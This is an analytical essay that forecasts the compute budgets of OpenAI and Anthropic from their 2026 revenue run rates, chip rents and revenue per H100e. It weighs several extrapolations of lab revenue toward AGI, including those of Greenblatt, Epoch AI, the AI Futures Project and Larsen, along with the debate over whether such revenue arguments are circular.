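The bottom-up estimate starts with the labs' combined run rate of $131 billion in October 2026 and assumes they spend 0.7 times their revenue on compute, as they did that autumn. It uses a chip price of $1.50 an hour for each H100e ($13,140 a year), roughly what OpenAI was paying in 2026.

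| Revenue growth per year | Run rate at the end of 2027 | Compute budget | H100e at $1.50 an hour | Price at which the budget buys 36 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | $470 billion | $330 billion | 25 million | $1.05 an hour |
| 4x | $660 billion | $460 billion | 35 million | $1.47 an hour |
| 7.5x | $1.4 trillion | $960 billion | 73 million | $3.05 an hour |

If revenue grows 3x a year, the labs can afford only 25 million of the 36 million H100e in the top-down estimate. They could afford the rest if rents fell by 30%, or if investors contributed another $140 billion a year. A drop that large would be normal if rents followed the improvement in chips, but rents rose in 2026. If neither happens, other companies will use the chips or manufacturers will make fewer of them.

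If revenue keeps growing at 7.5x, its pace in the first eight months of 2026, the labs will want 73 million H100e but get only 36 million. The price would have to double for supply and demand to match. The labs' compute budget would still be $960 billion, because they would pay twice as much per chip for half as many chips. The ceiling therefore limits computing power more directly than spending, so a forecaster who knows that chips will be scarce should lower the forecast of computing power but not necessarily that of spending.

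The price for new customers would have to rise further than the table shows, because long contracts fix the price of many chips. If a third of the 36 million chips cost $1.50 an hour under old contracts, the rest would have to cost about $3.80 for the average to reach $3.05.

Higher prices would also lead some smaller users to give up their chips, so the two labs would get more than 36% of the total and the price would rise less. Manufacturers and cloud companies would have a reason to build more, but most of the extra capacity would arrive after 2027 because of the long lead time.

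The two estimates aren't fully independent, since a lab's share depends on what it can pay. On these assumptions, they match when combined revenue grows about 4.1x a year. A forecaster who expects much faster growth should also expect higher rents, a larger share for the labs, or both.

### Revenue per unit of compute

A lab's revenue can grow faster than its compute only if it earns more from each chip:

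revenue growth = growth in compute × growth in revenue per unit of compute

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, used this relation in early 2026 to question whether Anthropic's revenue could keep growing 10x a year. If its compute only tripled each year, its revenue per unit of compute would have to grow 10 / 3 = 3.3x a year. He argued that Anthropic had increased revenue by moving chips from research to serving customers, but could not do this forever and would have to start charging more.

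The table shows each lab's run rate divided by Epoch AI's estimate of its compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's $21 billion is the combined run rate from You and Bye minus Anthropic's share. The October 2026 figures are based on the assumption that both labs' compute grew 4x a year.

| | Run rate, end of 2025 | Revenue per H100e | Run rate, October 2026 | Revenue per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $21 billion | $12,000 | $50 billion | about $9,000 |
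| Anthropic | $9 billion | $7,600 | $81 billion | about $21,000 |
| Both | $30 billion | $10,200 | $131 billion | about $14,000 |

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was about $1.40 per hour for each H100e, close to what it cost to rent one, and Anthropic's was about $0.86. Epoch AI's ranges for the labs' compute are wide enough to put OpenAI's figure anywhere from about $1.10 to $1.92 and Anthropic's from about $0.59 to $1.22. The labs' accounting also differs. OpenAI's revenue included a share of Microsoft's sales, but its chip count probably left out the chips Microsoft used for those sales, so its revenue per H100e looks somewhat too high.

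Anthropic's spending provides a check on its October figure. If its compute was growing 4x a year, it had about 2.8 million H100e in mid-August, the middle of the third quarter. Its compute bill of $9.9 billion for that quarter would then come to $1.58 per H100e-hour, which is a plausible price.

Anthropic's revenue per H100e nearly tripled in ten months, about as Kokotajlo's arithmetic required, while OpenAI's fell by a quarter. The two labs' combined revenue per H100e rose by less than 40%. Much of Anthropic's gain may have come from winning customers while OpenAI was adding capacity, so it is a poor basis for expecting the whole industry to triple its revenue per chip each year.

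### How Anthropic earned more from each chip

Besides raising prices, a lab can earn more per chip by getting more output from each one or by using more of its chips to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6x. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, or 1.6 times over ten months.

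If Anthropic's chips improved at the same rate, this leaves another 1.8x to explain. Raising the share of its compute that serves customers from 40% to 70% would be enough, even at unchanged prices. The 40% is reasonable, since most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went on research and training. But the 70% is calculated by assuming that prices did not change, and selling more of its expensive models would have the same effect as a price increase.

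Anthropic lowered the prices of some new models in 2026, but it also made some customers pay more in a way that a forecaster looking only at price lists would have missed. The Information reported that in April Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their existing plans to run outside tools, such as the open-source agent OpenClaw, and told them to buy extra capacity instead.

Demand for compute seems to have been growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the number of tokens the world could serve was growing 3–4x a year, while demand was growing about 10x. That gap is about as large as the one Kokotajlo identified, and higher prices, limits on use or more efficient models must close it.

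The shortage is clearest in the rents labs pay for chips. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* reports that short-term rents had risen 40% since February 2026 and that large customers were paying much more. Google agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's chips for $920 million a month, or about $11.50 per chip-hour, which the essay estimates is twice the short-term price. It argues that smarter models earn more from the same chip, so labs will be willing to pay higher rents. Chip owners would then receive part of any increase in revenue per H100e, and the labs' compute budgets would grow faster than their computing power.

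OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, so it earned roughly $24,000 a year from each H100e that served customers. It could raise its overall revenue per chip by giving customers a larger share, but its researchers want more compute too. *Data Insights* reports that the researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month in autumn 2026. These agents need the same kind of computing capacity as paying customers, so research can use more of a lab's chips even when the lab is not training a larger model.

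Another year of 10x revenue growth on 3x compute growth would require Anthropic to earn about $71,000 per H100e. Tunguz (2026), in *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory*, quotes an analyst who put Anthropic's revenue as high as $50 million per megawatt of capacity serving customers. With the mix of chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025, that is about $58,000 per H100e. Anthropic would therefore have to earn more per H100e across its entire fleet, including research chips, than the analyst's highest figure for the chips that serve customers.

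## Revenue trends extended to the size of the world economy

Kokotajlo made his point about revenue per chip in reply to a much longer projection by Thomas Larsen, another co-author of AI 2027. In early 2026, Larsen extended Anthropic's revenue trend to $10 trillion a year, almost a tenth of world output. Most other forecasters who have made similar calculations wanted to estimate when AGI would arrive, but each projection also implies a compute budget.

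### Four extrapolations

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated when AI might account for 20% of the American economy, or about $6 trillion a year. He assumed that AI companies earn a tenth of the value they create, so they would need $600 billion of revenue from the United States. He put their worldwide revenue in 2025 at $20 billion, half of it from the United States, and assumed it would triple every year. Growing from $10 billion to $600 billion would then take ln 60 / ln 3 = 3.7 years, until early or mid-2029, when worldwide revenue would be $1.2 trillion. If AI companies earned a third of the value, they would need $2 trillion from the United States, which they would reach about a year later.

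Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, used revenue to check whether companies could afford to keep scaling up. If recent trends continued, the largest models of 2030 would need 1,000 times the compute of those in 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. Revenue tripling each year would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. The report did not try to date AGI, citing too much uncertainty about the gaps in current models and benchmarks.

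AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) extended the frontier labs' revenue until it made up most of the world economy. A few months later, Larsen projected only Anthropic's revenue. He argued that the leading company would be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrived, which would put AGI between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028 if Anthropic's revenue stayed on trend.

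| Projection | Starting revenue | Growth per year | End point | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | $20 billion in 2025, half of it American | 3x | $600 billion from the US in the first half of 2029 | about 35% before 2030 |
| Epoch AI | billions of dollars for the largest labs | 3x | hundreds of billions before 2030 | growth likely to continue to 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | $20 billion at the end of 2025 | 4.1x | $100 trillion around the end of 2031 | some weight, but less than its main model |
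| Larsen | $10 billion for Anthropic at the end of 2025 | 10x | $10 trillion at the end of 2028 | growth will probably slow |

Nobody in the table treats the trend as a firm forecast. Greenblatt disliked the method and expected growth to slow, possibly because chip factories would run out of capacity around 2029. He thought the usual levelling-off of a new product might matter less for AI, since most of the growth came from better technology. Larsen was doubtful about the growth rate in his argument but more confident about the revenue range at which AGI would arrive.

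### How far the dates move

Under constant growth, the time to reach a target is the logarithm of the total increase divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For the AI Futures Project's figures, this is

ln($100 trillion / $20 billion) / ln 4.1 = 8.52 / 1.41 = 6.0 years.

Halving the growth factor to 2.05x gives 8.52 / 0.72 = 11.9 years, which moves the date from around the end of 2031 to late 2037. Halving the starting revenue instead would add only six months.

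| Growth per year from $20 billion at the end of 2025 | Reaches $10 trillion | Reaches $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | September 2028 | September 2029 |
| 4.1x | May 2030 | around the end of 2031 |
| 3x | August 2031 | October 2033 |
| 2.05x | August 2034 | November 2037 |

A gradual slowdown can matter even more. Suppose growth starts at 4.1x a year and its logarithmic rate falls by 10% a year. Growth is then 3.6x after one year and 3.1x after two, and revenue reaches $100 trillion in 2035. If the rate falls by 20% a year instead, growth is 3.1x after one year and 2.5x after two, and revenue never passes about $11 trillion. Two or three years of data would barely be enough to distinguish these paths.

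So far the labs are ahead of the AI Futures Project's trend. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of $131 billion at the end of October 2026. If it grew 4.1x a year from there, it would reach $100 trillion in July 2031, about half a year before the original date. Kokotajlo had written that growth of 4x or more in 2026 would be evidence for earlier AGI, and growth of 2x or less would be evidence for later AGI. The two labs' combined run rate grew 4.4x in the first ten months of the year.

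Larsen's projection also looks accurate for its first year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times as large as a year before, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026). But that comparison includes the burst of sales in early 2026, and from late May to October the run rate grew at only 3.6x a year. At that pace, Anthropic would still reach about $100 billion at the end of December, in line with Larsen's trend, but it would not reach $10 trillion until August 2030, 20 months after his date.

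You and Bye use the long extrapolation to estimate how long the labs' revenue can keep growing at its current pace. If the two labs kept tripling their revenue, they would match the largest technology companies within one or two years. In less than four years, their revenue would equal the amount by which the world economy now grows in a year. Growth therefore has to slow within about six years unless AI transforms the economy, but the extrapolation does not show which will happen.

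### The compute budgets they imply

In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about 0.7 times their revenue run rate on compute. Applying the same multiple to the projections gives these budgets:

| Projection | Annual revenue | Compute budget |
|---|---|---|
| 3x growth from $20 billion in 2025, as in *AI in 2030* | $540 billion in 2028 | $380 billion |
| Greenblatt | $1.2 trillion in 2029 | $840 billion |
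| Larsen | $10 trillion at the end of 2028 | $7 trillion |
| AI Futures Project | $100 trillion around the end of 2031 | $70 trillion |

The first two budgets are large but possible, since the world already invests nearly $1 trillion a year in AI. The last is more than half of what the world now produces in a year, so the multiple would have to fall long before revenue got that high.

Larsen's projection becomes doubtful sooner, because revenue would grow much faster than computing power. If Anthropic's computing power kept growing 4x a year, the company would have about 76 million H100e at the end of 2028. At $1.50 an hour each, these would cost $1 trillion a year, a tenth of the projected revenue. To reach that revenue, each H100e would have to earn about $131,000 a year, six times as much as in October 2026. Chip owners would presumably charge much higher rents if their customers earned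 that much, so Anthropic's compute budget could approach $7 trillion for the same 76 million H100e.

Anthropic's compute commitments are smaller than they would be if it expected revenue to grow this fast. EconoTimes reports that they total $451.6 billion through the end of 2030. Anthropic will probably sign more contracts, but lead times would make it hard to add several trillion dollars' worth of capacity by 2028.

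One reader of Larsen's argument pointed out that, on current trends, Anthropic's revenue would reach $10 trillion a year at the end of 2028 and OpenAI's only $800 billion. OpenAI could then make more money by renting its chips to Anthropic than by using them itself. SpaceX has already made a deal of this kind for Colossus 1, so compute could move to whichever lab earns the most from it.

*AI in 2030* avoids most of these problems because it starts from the cost of training. The price of the largest clusters had been growing 1.9x a year, so its 2030 cluster costs a fifth as much as Aschenbrenner's. A $200 billion cluster needs about $106 billion of revenue a year, assuming a 10% return and a five-year life. OpenAI and Anthropic together already earn more than that, though they also have to pay for the rest of their compute.

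### The feedback loop

The long projections assume that labs can keep paying for progress by earning revenue from better models and spending it on compute to improve them further. According to Epoch AI, steady revenue growth would let developers see evidence that each investment had paid off before making the next, larger one.

One turn of this loop takes about two years if new capacity takes 18 months to arrive and the lab needs another six months to train and release a model. Larsen's three-year projection allows for only one and a half turns. The labs can move faster by spending investors' money in anticipation of revenue, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Their compute then depends on investors' confidence as well as past sales.

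The loop does not necessarily sustain exponential growth by itself. The AI Futures Project found that the leading lab's revenue had grown 10x for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many AI benchmarks. It also assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points, *c*. If a lab always spends the same share of revenue on training, an increase in revenue by a factor *F* leads on the next turn to a further increase of

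*F*<sup>*c*/15</sup>.

Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 7.5. A tenfold rise in revenue then pays for ten times the compute, which adds 7.5 points and raises revenue another 3.2x. The next round raises it 1.8x, and the increases keep shrinking, so total growth approaches 100x. If *c* were 15 or more, each round would multiply revenue by at least as much as the one before, and the loop could sustain itself.

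Other sources of growth can sustain the loop when *c* is lower. Better algorithms get more capability from the same chips, and AI systems that speed up research would strengthen this effect. Chips also become cheaper, and existing models spread to new customers. Forecasting constant growth therefore requires an estimate of how much past growth came from compute, which can't be inferred from total revenue alone.

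Investors' expectations could also make compute budgets grow much faster than revenue. Epoch AI cites a simplified economic model in which a large enough training run can automate all work. In that model, the optimal level of AI investment soon rises to more than a tenth of world output. Investors would pay for compute long before customers did, so current revenue would be a poor guide to the budget. But if models stopped improving, companies might cut spending on training and sell their existing models at a lower cost.

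### The circularity objection

Larsen argues that Anthropic's revenue will reach trillions of dollars if the trend continues, that only AGI could earn so much, and that AGI will therefore arrive by then. A critic objected that if only AGI could earn so much, anyone who expects the revenue has already assumed AGI. The critic compared the argument to extending a puppy's growth until it is larger than any known dog, then concluding that it must be a mutant.

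Another participant answered that puppies are known to stop growing, while AI could in principle do all the work that people do. The critic agreed that AGI might well arrive soon and objected only to counting the future revenue as separate evidence for it, since someone who doubts AGI will doubt the revenue for the same reason.

One reply largely settled the dispute by treating revenue growth as a measure of how fast AI is improving. On this reading, if present growth continues, Anthropic's models will take over large parts of the economy within a few years. The critic accepted this version, which does not include the claim that future revenue is evidence for AGI.

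A small example shows how much the revenue already earned can tell a forecaster. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. They think revenue growth of at least 4x in 2026 is 80% likely if AGI is on course to arrive by then, and 40% likely if it is not. After seeing 4x growth, the chance should rise to

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 33%.

A second year of equally strong evidence would raise the probability to 50%. Extending the trend line through 2028 adds no evidence, because nobody has observed those years.

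Commenters also disputed the revenue threshold. One argued that $100 billion is a very low bar for AGI, since Walmart earns $700 billion a year and Toyota $330 billion. A defender of the threshold replied that Walmart mostly captures spending that would happen anyway. That distinction is fair, but some spending on AI also replaces spending on software and staff. Others thought that models only slightly better than today's could earn $10 trillion after another decade of spreading through the economy.

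Kokotajlo agreed and suggested limiting the argument to the next few years. If a lab earned $10 trillion by 2029, companies would not have had time to build products around merely improved versions of today's models and reorganise whole industries. Only AI that could directly replace human professionals would bring in that much money so quickly. This argument is better than one based on a revenue level alone, but it still depends on growth continuing.

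Circularity is a bigger problem for projecting compute budgets than for forecasting AGI. As with FutureSearch's agents, revenue from AGI would come too late to pay for the chips that AGI requires. Until that revenue arrives, the budget depends on what current products earn and what investors will lend.

### Zoom, Moderna and Nvidia

One commenter defended Larsen's projection by pointing out how unusual Anthropic's growth was for a company of its size. Anthropic had tripled its run rate from about $10 billion in one quarter.

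Another commenter replied with two companies whose revenue surged during the Covid-19 pandemic. Zoom briefly doubled its revenue every quarter with a run rate above $1 billion, and Moderna grew about 2.5x in one quarter of 2021 from a run rate of $7 billion. Growth at both companies then collapsed. The commenter also mentioned Nvidia, which kept doubling its revenue each year after its run rate passed $100 billion.

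Comparisons with Zoom and Moderna make Anthropic look even more exceptional. The pandemic created sudden demand for both companies' products, yet they grew more slowly than Anthropic at its fastest, and from smaller revenues. Anthropic's sales grew because its products improved, without any such emergency. Nvidia's growth also came from AI, so it is not an independent example.

The answer is convincing about the cause of the surge but less informative about how long it will last. Coding agents may have crossed a one-time threshold, and You and Bye think growth could settle down quickly afterward. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 2.4x to 1.5x in the third quarter of 2026, without any event like the end of a pandemic.

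Zoom kept most of its new revenue after growth stopped, while Moderna lost most of its vaccine sales. If Anthropic's revenue stayed flat like Zoom's, it would not cover the company's compute contracts through 2030, but cash, credit and the share sale could just about make up the difference. They would not be enough if revenue fell by a third.

### Revenue as a measure of capability

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, replaced the simple extrapolation with one that links revenue to capability. They wanted to predict the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading lab would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Their method has three steps:

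1. They fit a curve showing how the leading lab's revenue rises with its models' ECI score.
2. They guess how much the lab will earn when it first has an Automated Coder, and read the matching score off the curve.
3. They use a separate model of compute, researchers and AI-assisted research to estimate when a lab will reach that score.

Suppose, for illustration, that the leading lab earns $70 billion and the threshold is $500 billion. If revenue grows 6x for every 15 points of progress, the lab needs another 16.5 points. That would take 13 months at 15 points a year, the pace the AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026. If data-centre construction slowed and progress fell to 10 points a year, it would take 20 months. A curve fitted to revenue and calendar time would still give 13 months, because it doesn't account for the slowdown.

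The project acknowledges weaknesses in the method. A lab can raise its revenue without improving its models, by charging more or by moving chips from research to customers. Even if prices and chip use stayed the same, revenue might not rise exponentially with the score. Nobody knows the right threshold, and a tenfold error in it would move the date by a year or more.

The forecast therefore gave more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x in August 2026, that the gain above 1x doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20x. The gain would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. This threshold is easier to justify than one for revenue, but current uplift is hard to measure. Estimates ranged from 1.04x in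 one study to 4x in a survey of Anthropic's employees. Starting from 1.2x instead of 2x would move the date to May 2029.

Three methods, based on revenue, uplift and the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, gave similar dates. The AI Futures Project found this encouraging, but the same people chose the parameters for all three and admitted that they might have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

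In the simple projections, revenue grows on its own and pays for compute. In the new method, assumptions about compute help determine capability, which determines revenue. A forecaster can start with a compute budget, estimate the revenue from the resulting models, and check whether it covers the cost. If revenue grows 6x for every 15-point gain in capability, a slowdown from 15 to 10 points a year would reduce annual revenue growth from 6x to 3.3x. A compute budget that depended on 6x growth would then need more money from investors.

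By November 2026, the project had found evidence it considered more important than revenue. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) concluded that AI able to replace all of a lab's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless labs deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo had previously given this only a 50% chance before 2029.

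Revenue growth has not yet accelerated to match. If progress doubled from 15 to 30 points a year and the old relation of 10x per 15 points still held, revenue would grow 100x a year, far faster than Anthropic's recent 3.6x. Some of the new capability may not have reached customers yet, and the compute shortage may have held back sales. The relation between capability and revenue may also have weakened. If so, faster AI progress would add less to compute budgets than we would expect from the earlier data.
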